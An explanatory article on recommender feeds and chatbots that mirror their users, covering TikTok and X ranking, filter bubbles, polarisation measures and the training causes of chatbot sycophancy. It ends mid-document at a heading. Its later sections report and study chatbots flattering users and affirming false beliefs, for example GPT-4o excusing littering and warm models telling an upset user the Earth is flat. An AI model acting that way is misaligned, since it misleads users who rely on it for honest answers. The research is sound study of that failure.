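# Systems that mirror their users' preferences: effects on relationships, polarisation and mutual accountability

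## What does it mean for a system to mirror its user?

Many of the systems people use for news, entertainment and advice adapt to each user. A video app orders its clips by predicting what each viewer will watch, and a chatbot bases its replies on what each user has typed. Both tend to give people back some of what they already like or believe. Writers have argued about this tendency for about thirty years, first in relation to newspapers, then search engines and social media, and recently chatbots.

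TikTok is a simple example. Its main screen, the For You page, plays a stream of short videos without the viewer having to follow anyone or search for anything. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, set up automated accounts that each behaved like a viewer with a single interest. Each account searched for its topic, watched the first 25 results, then scrolled through 200 clips on the For You page, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the rest within about two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of the clips shown to the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, found higher shares (67.4% for gaming, 52.3% for food) using bots that also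 liked the clips and followed the people who made them. People have more varied interests than these accounts, so an ordinary feed is probably more mixed.

In the other case, the system takes its user's side in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns, without the other person taking part. One version endorsed what the person had done about as readily as leading commercial systems do, while the other disapproved. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from one to seven.

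### The basic terms

TikTok's For You page comes from a *recommender system*, software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user by predicting the user's response. A chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) writes this prediction as p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎), the probability of a word given all the words before it. A model that adapts to individuals also bases its prediction on the user, written as p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user number i.

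*Personalisation* means adapting a system's output to one user, using data about that user. *Mirroring* is a system's tendency to return to a user what its record of that user, or the conversation so far, suggests the user already likes or believes. A tutoring program that finds out what a pupil has not understood, and drills exactly that, personalises without mirroring. A chatbot that keeps no record of its users can still mirror, because its reply depends on the preceding text, including what the user has just typed. Someone who begins with "my sister overreacted again" may already have tilted the reply towards that view.

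*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants. Telling someone who is in the right that they are right is therefore not sycophantic. Early tests checked for agreement with false statements of fact. Cheng and colleagues study what they call *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, which can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it both disagrees with them and flatters them. The Decoder cites another exchange from the study, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o commended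 the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

### Behaviour, wishes and beliefs

What a system mirrors matters a good deal. TikTok's feed mostly mirrors past behaviour, and nobody asks viewers whether their time was well spent. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier bot studies, found that watching a clip had the strongest effect on later recommendations, and that the effect grew the longer the bot watched.

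A system can instead mirror what people say they want. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, and Kaplan and colleagues compared pressing it with skipping videos, using copies of an account that had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking clips made up 30.5% of the videos shown to copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically no different from that of an account with no history. But the button is inside the share menu or behind a long press, and many viewers may never find it. When accounts started watching cooking clips again, the topic came back in all five runs for those that had skipped the clips, and less often for those that had used the button. Chatbot users can state their wishes in words. CJR quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that when a user asks the company's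 model to be conservative, "it should reflect you."

Beliefs are harder to mirror because the system has to guess them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, then had two models explain political topics with and without that history. One model's guesses about a person's politics were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, the other's for 45%. The explanations moved towards the user's outlook only when the model guessed accurately, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The shift was modest and the sample was a small group of students, but the result suggests that a model can slant its explanations towards a user who never asked it to and never stated a view.

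### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea began as a promise in *Being Digital* (1995), where Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newswire, catch every broadcast and write a personal summary. He called the resulting newspaper *The Daily Me*, "printed in an edition of one" (quoted in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions). People tend to forget its companion, *The Daily Us*, meant for Sunday afternoons, when a reader might prefer to come across things by chance. Readers would control the selection themselves, using a knob like a volume control to move between the two and a slider to shift the news politically from left to right.

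In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) treated the Daily Me as a threat, while granting that the internet was in many ways good for democracy and that newspapers had biases of their own. Sunstein argued that perfect filtering would remove two things a diverse society needs. First, people must come across material they would not have chosen, as they do on a public street, where they meet protesters and beggars as well as friends. Second, most citizens need some experiences in common, or they will struggle to understand one another and solve problems together.

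Sunstein added a mechanism called *group polarisation*, in which a group of like-minded people discussing an issue tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. One explanation is that the group produces more arguments for its own side, so its members hear a lopsided sample. Another is that people want to look good to the group and adjust towards its dominant view. Both explanations come from research on people talking to each other. A feed or a chatbot could plausibly also give its user a lopsided sample of arguments, but it is less clear that people care in the same way about looking good to a chatbot.

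In 2011, the internet activist Eli Pariser described a kind of mirroring that users do not control. In his talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he said that conservative friends' posts had disappeared from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. He had deliberately kept the conservatives as friends, and Facebook had not consulted him. He called the result a *filter bubble*, a personal universe of information in which users do not decide what gets in and cannot see what gets left out. *The Filter Bubble* (2011), The Marginalian's interview with Pariser, makes the complaint that the things people are likely to click on are not the things they need to know. The talk makes a similar point with film rentals. People add *Rashomon* to their queue because they would like to be someone who has watched it, but then watch *Ace Ventura* for the fourth time. A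 system that mirrors their behaviour will favour films like *Ace Ventura* over the ones they aspire to watch.

Pariser's evidence was weak. He showed two friends' results for the search "Egypt" during the uprising there. One page was full of the protests and the other had nothing about them. Two screenshots cannot separate the effect of a person's opinions from that of location or chance. Pariser's example made the worry vivid, but he left it to others to measure the effect.

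The worry has since extended to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues suggested that personalised language models might combine the known risks of language models with those of recommenders. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, concedes that personalisation in these models could go further than in a feed, since the model summarises and analyses information as well as finding it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that reinforcement inside a private conversation is also harder to notice. Chatbots can also write new material to fit each user, whereas recommenders can only choose from existing material, most of it made by other people for other audiences.

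Still, the danger may be a flattening of opinion, which is almost the opposite of a bubble. The 2026 paper also cites a finding that, after prolonged use of a language model, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70%.

### Three terms that people confuse

The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, usefully distinguishes "filter bubble" from "echo chamber" by cause, though public debate often treats them as the same thing. A *filter bubble* is a narrowed view of the world that algorithmic selection produces for one person. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear their own views from one another, with or without an algorithm, as can happen in a village pub. *Selective exposure* is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them, as when a socialist buys a socialist newspaper.

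The same narrow media diet could come from any of these, and the remedy would depend on which. Changing a ranking algorithm will do little for someone who goes directly to a partisan website every morning. The Reuters Institute also points out that data from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an echo chamber, because someone with a fiercely partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC.

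### Two meanings of polarisation

*Attitude extremity* is how far a person's view on an issue lies from the midpoint of the scale. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other side. Suppose a voter places herself at 5 on a seven-point scale about gun control, where 4 is the midpoint. She rates her warmth towards her own party at 80 out of 100 and towards the other party at 40, a gap of 40. If she moves to 7 on gun control and her feelings don't change, her extremity rises from 1 to 3 and her affective gap stays at 40. If she stays at 5 but her warmth towards the other party falls to 15, her affective gap grows to 65 and her extremity stays at 1.

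The Reuters Institute reports that ideological polarisation, meaning how much people disagree about political issues, has declined over the long run in many countries, while affective polarisation has risen in some of them. An experiment that finds no change in one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### How to read the experiments

People who use flattering chatbots a lot may differ from people who do not in many ways, such as how lonely they are. A *randomised experiment* deals with this by assigning people to treatments at random. The groups are then alike on average before the experiment starts, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

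The quarrel experiment compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral version, so the one-point gap is the difference between approval and disapproval. Some of that gap may come from the critical chatbot lowering people's scores. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a study with more useful comparisons. In that study, 1,083 Americans in four groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and one group used the chatbot without special instructions.

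*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data. Otherwise they can measure twenty outcomes and report only the two that gave the results they wanted. Cheng and colleagues preregistered their main tests. They also analysed the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, but they label this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests.

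Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into a standardised effect size. The usual one is *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

By convention, d = 0.2 counts as small. If men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, two groups of men with d = 0.2 between them differ by 1.4 cm on average, which is too small to notice easily. A man picked at random from the taller group would be taller than a man picked at random from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A small shift in the average has a larger proportional effect at the extremes, and the extremes may be what matters for political extremism. If scores follow a bell curve, raising the average by 0.2 standard deviations increases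 the share of people above a cutoff two standard deviations over the original average from 2.3% to 3.6%.

### The claims to test

The old worry about the Daily Me contains several claims, any of which could be true without the others. The most basic is that mirroring narrows what a person sees. Sunstein's claim about common experience is separate, because two people can each see varied material and have none of it in common. Another is that mirroring polarises people, in either of the senses above. Each claim needs separate tests for feeds and chatbots, because the two work so differently.

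The last two claims concern people who know each other. One is that a machine that always affirms its user will weaken close relationships, perhaps because friends and partners sometimes object and so come to seem like hard work. The other is that such a machine removes *mutual accountability*, a relation in which each party may make demands of the other, must answer for its own conduct, and faces consequences if it doesn't.

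## How does a recommender learn a person's preferences and feed them back?

A recommender has only records of what people do when a post appears on their screen, such as how long they look at it and whether they like it, reply to it or hide it. It cannot observe what they think of the post. The social network X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published enough of its code to show how software turns such records into a feed.

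### From a few thousand posts to 35

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through X's August 2026 code with the help of AI, traces what happens when someone opens the For You feed. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, and another searches the rest of X for posts that look promising for that person. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate, including how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it or mute its author, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.

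The software combines these predictions into one score per post, ranks the posts by score and keeps the top 50. X shows 35 of them and holds the other 15 as spares, because it checks whether it may show each post only after ranking them, and some posts fail that check.

The person's reactions can then change the feed quickly, even while the model stays the same, because recent actions are part of the input to the next search. The reactions also become training data, and retraining changes the model's predictions more slowly. These records cover only posts that the feed has shown, so if someone's feed stops including gardening, X gets no further evidence about whether that person likes gardening.

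### Collaborative filtering

The prediction step estimates how a person will respond to something new to them. *Collaborative filtering* bases this estimate on other people's behaviour and does not need information about what the items have in common. If many people who watched videos about bread also watched videos about sharpening knives, someone who has watched only the bread videos will probably be interested in the knife videos too.

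A common version gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called a vector. If pᵤ is the vector of user u and qᵢ the vector of item i, the product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item:

pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + …

Suppose each vector has two numbers. A user at (2, −1) and a video at (1.5, 0.5) have a dot product of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. For the same user, a video at (−0.5, 1) gives −2. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) turn such products into probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The user then has a 92% chance of interacting with the first video and a 12% chance of interacting with the second.

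Koley and Digrajkar's program learns these numbers from users' interactions. It takes pairs in which a user interacted with an item and an equal number of random pairs in which the user did not, then adjusts the vectors until their products distinguish the two kinds of pair. Because the simulated network keeps changing, the program retrains every five time steps. With retraining, it ranked a real interaction above a random pair about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without retraining, the figure fell to 71% by step 50.

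X also uses learned vectors to find posts by strangers, combining a lasting vector for each user with that user's recent actions. A feed built this way reflects the user's own record and, in part, the tastes of people with similar records, which is how it can show the user something they like but had never looked for.

### What the score rewards

A single score requires a decision about how much each kind of reaction is worth. The standard solution is a weighted sum:

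score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will react to the post in a particular way, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Twitter was the first major social media platform to release its weights, in spring 2023, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon revised the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

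In a simplified example with two posts and only replies and likes, the model estimates that a user has a 5% chance of replying to the first post and a 5% chance of liking it. For the second post, it estimates a 1% chance of a reply and a 12% chance of a like.

First post: 0.05 × 13.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.70

Second post: 0.01 × 13.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.195

The user is more than twice as likely to like the second post, yet the first scores over three times as high. A reply counts the same whether it is thanks or abuse. A post that makes someone angry enough to reply can therefore outrank one they would have enjoyed.

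The weights apply to predictions of what one viewer will do, not to counts of past likes or reports. X's 2026 weight for reporting a post is −234, so if the model gives a viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points for that viewer. The weight is so large because reports are rare, and a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score. A like is still worth 0.5, which led people online to conclude wrongly that one report cancels 468 likes.

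### What X has published since

X released new code in January 2026, but it remained unclear how the system weighted content (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). X released the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). A reply now has a weight of 5, and copying a link has a weight of 20. X adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post when the viewer and the poster follow each other, so a likely reply to such a post counts four times as much as a likely reply to any other.

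Under these weights, the first post in the example scores 0.275 and the second 0.11, so the order is the same. But if the model also predicted a 1% chance that the user would copy the second post's link, that post would gain 0.20 and rank first. The user and the posts would not have changed, so a feed's estimate of what someone likes depends partly on the weights a company chooses.

X's ranking formula now also counts passive behaviour. The 2023 version left out how long a person pauses on a post while scrolling, which Narayanan welcomed because people stare at trashy content they would never choose to share. The 2026 version gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. A predicted minute therefore adds 0.24, as much as a 48% chance of a like, although the effect in practice depends on how X scales its predictions. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was building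 models to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) adds that X had not explained how much influence these models would have. Reading a long post to the end is probably better evidence of interest than pausing on a shocking one, but in both cases X has to infer the interest from behaviour.

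After adding up a post's score, X adjusts it in several ways, some of which reduce repetition. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. Posts by strangers keep 75%. Another step lowers the scores of posts that are too similar to one another. X may also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place.

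Outsiders cannot work out what a given person will see, even with all the weights public, because the predictions come from models that X trained on its users' behaviour. Narayanan argued that this data matters much more than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will tend to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The feed's effects on people over time are even harder to work out from the code, because they depend on how people respond.

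### A small preference can fill a feed

A simple calculation shows why the response matters. Suppose a viewer clicks on 55% of the posts they see about topic A and 45% of those about topic B. The feed starts out evenly split. After each round, the software multiplies each topic's share by its click rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. If s is the share of topic A, the next share is

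s′ = 0.55s / (0.55s + 0.45(1 − s))

The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, in every round. After ten rounds it is 7.4 to 1, and A takes up 88% of the feed. Anyone who judged the viewer by this feed would think they strongly preferred A, but their taste has not changed, and they still like B almost as much.

The result depends heavily on the updating rule. A feed that gave each topic a share in proportion to its click rate would stay at 55% A, while one that always chose the topic with the higher rate would show only A from the second round. Keeping some slots out of the loop greatly limits the narrowing. If the software always splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the two topics and applies the multiplying rule to the rest, A levels off at about 67%. X's rules against repetition may have a similar effect, so the runaway version is more useful for explaining the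 mechanism than for predicting how much a real feed narrows, which has to be measured.

### If tastes change as well

So far the viewer's preferences have stayed fixed. But people sometimes come to like what they see often, in which case the feed also changes their preferences. Suppose that after each round the viewer's click rate for A moves a tenth of the way towards A's share of the feed, and the rate for B falls by the same amount. Everything else is the same as in the first calculation.

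| Round | Share of A if taste is fixed | Share of A if taste changes | Changing viewer's click rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% | 73% |

The two feeds end up fairly similar, but only the second viewer's preferences have changed. If the company resets the feed to an even split, the first viewer goes back to clicking on 55% of A and 45% of B, while the second now clicks on 73% of A and 27% of B. The reset feed feels wrong to the second viewer, and the loop starts again from a much stronger preference.

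The first viewer's overall click rate rises from 50% to about 54%, while the second viewer's rises to about 73%. Judging by clicks alone, the company would think its recommender had become much better at finding what the second viewer likes, when part of the gain came from changing what that viewer likes. A system trained to maximise clicks over a long period could get more clicks by making its users' tastes more lopsided, even if nobody intended it to. Such a change isn't necessarily bad. Someone who comes to love jazz through a feed may be glad their preferences shifted.

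Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, model the same kind of loop for opinions, which they place on a scale from −1 to 1. For a user with no social contacts, their rule comes down to this:

next opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × (a × current opinion + b × creator's opinion)

Here λ is the user's stubbornness, and a and b add up to 1. Suppose λ, a and b are all one half, the user starts at 0.2, and the closest available creator is at 0.6. The user moves to 0.30 after one step and eventually settles at 0.33. If there had been a creator at exactly 0.2, the recommender would have mirrored the user perfectly and the user would not have moved. In this model, the pull on a lone user comes from the gap between their view and the closest available creator's.

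Creators in the model also adapt, shifting their opinions towards those of the audiences the recommender sends them. When the recommender always looks for the closest match, creators' opinions form clusters, and users' opinions cluster more when recommended content influences them more strongly. Schüepp and colleagues assume that people are most satisfied by content that matches their views, so the results depend on that assumption and don't measure how quickly real tastes or opinions change.

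### Reactions and stated wishes

*Revealed preferences* are the wishes that people's behaviour suggests, and *stated preferences* are the ones they put into words. The two may well be the same, and if they are, it matters little that an engagement feed relies on behaviour.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each person's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed, which a reverse chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like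 it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also gave the tweet's leaning and said how it made them feel about each political side.

The comparison with the chronological feed accounts for whom people had chosen to follow, which many earlier studies did not. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The study measured these feelings just after people read each tweet, so it does not establish any lasting change in attitudes.

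When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, people rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed's, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer than the chronological feed did. The algorithm therefore appears to serve users better when judged by time spent than when judged by their ratings.

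The sample, recruited entirely from a website for paid online tasks, was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. X has also since replaced its ranking model, so the effects may differ in size on the current feed. The gap between what people reacted to and what they asked for is harder to attribute to the sample, because the same people supplied both feeds and all the answers.

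An engagement feed therefore mirrors people's reactions, which can differ from the preferences they would endorse. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking each person's roughly twenty tweets and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the one the engagement algorithm chose. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The users' stated preferences favoured less anger but also less of the other side, though with only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to keep.

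## Why do chatbots agree with their users?

Much of a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users comes from training that ended before they typed anything. That training draws on other people's judgements about which answers are better, and increasingly on the judgements of other AI models. A chatbot can therefore flatter a new user in its first reply, whereas a feed learns from the reactions of the person using it.

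### Training on comparisons

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, which comes first, the model learns to predict the next word. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns from sample requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Many developers then add *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer they chose.

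Nobody could judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers use people's choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer according to how much people would probably like it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

This is the same logistic function that some recommenders use. Suppose a user is wrong about something, and answer 1 agrees with them while answer 2 corrects them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the formula fits their choices when that answer's score is higher than the other's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

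The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a limit, this can drive a chatbot towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. The best possible chatbot by this standard has a simple form:

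new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise from even to 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then agrees about 98% of the time and hardly ever corrects the user, even though the raters were divided. With β at 1, it would have agreed 60% of the time, just as the raters did, so the near-unanimity comes from how strongly the training favours the answers raters prefer.

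*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula, with a β that is the inverse of the one here, to show when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic. The formula does not itself favour agreement, and the result depends on which kind of answer scores higher when the user is wrong. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, agreement would have fallen to 2%. But training can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh that average.

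The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model agrees with a false claim only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap raises the rate to about 5%. A chatbot is therefore probably fairly unlikely to agree with a user who names the wrong capital of France, but more likely to agree with one who says they were right to shout at their sister, since the starting model might have agreed or disagreed. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

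### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the main early evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data collected by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used these labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped an answer to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. With β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, set to 0.1,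 a 56% preference turns an even split between two answers into about 92 to 8.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected them with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the correct answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The answers were addressed to someone else and so did not flatter the raters, who probably could not tell which answer was right. Developers would need a different remedy for that than for raters who prefer flattery.

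More recent work has weakened the case that raters are to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three preference datasets, separating cases where the user deserved agreement from cases where they did not. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right.

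The exceptions matter for personal advice, though. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a chatbot learns therefore depends a good deal on whose preferences the developer collects and how.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation more directly. They took three small models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. These are the scores on a test of flattery in personal advice, where a higher score means more sycophancy:

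| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the rise in scores came before preference training. Across the three tests, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In another test, which measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, the models did worst right after pretraining and better after fine-tuning.

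Larger models may behave differently. Much of the fine-tuning material also came from bigger chatbots that had been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have influenced it indirectly. However, Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. It is hard to blame the raters alone, because a developer can teach a chatbot to reassure people just by choosing reassuring example answers.

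Developers also use AI models to do some of the judging, which can unintentionally teach chatbots to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 20 such sets of criteria, one at a time. On average, it wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

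### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable involved ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

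OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, much as X weights predicted reactions to a post. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

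OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. A trial that measures how much people like a chatbot is unlikely to catch one that is too agreeable. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeing one.

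### Warmth

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can also make it agree with users more, even when nobody intends to change what it tells them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. In an example from the paper, a user who is feeling down writes that they think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathises and tells the user they are right.

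The researchers tested the models on medical questions, trivia, conspiracy theories and common falsehoods. The warm versions had higher error rates on all of them, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. A person who is upset and mistaken is therefore especially likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model.

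Fine-tuning can reduce a model's overall ability, so the researchers checked for that. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on general knowledge. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also led to more errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

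The method used only example replies, without raters' comparisons, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that examples alone can teach a model to agree. This may be because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns their style also learns that habit. Commercial developers may use more careful methods, and the researchers do not claim that every way of making a chatbot warm would have this effect.

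### Memory

Many services now add stored information about the user to the text that the model receives. A memory system extracts short notes from past conversations, finds the ones that seem relevant and inserts them into the new conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three such systems and concluded that they may increase sycophancy. In a study of real chats, Jain and colleagues found that agreement increased most when the model had a memory profile of the user.

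To find out what kind of added text makes models agree more, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message was designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

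Length alone did not make the models more agreeable. A long exchange about mathematics and science lowered the rate by 1.5 points, while long conversations containing personal material raised it by roughly 2 points, even when the material came from a different user. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The memories chatbots keep of real users are patchier than these profiles, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller. In its explanation of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

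### Flattery without a false claim

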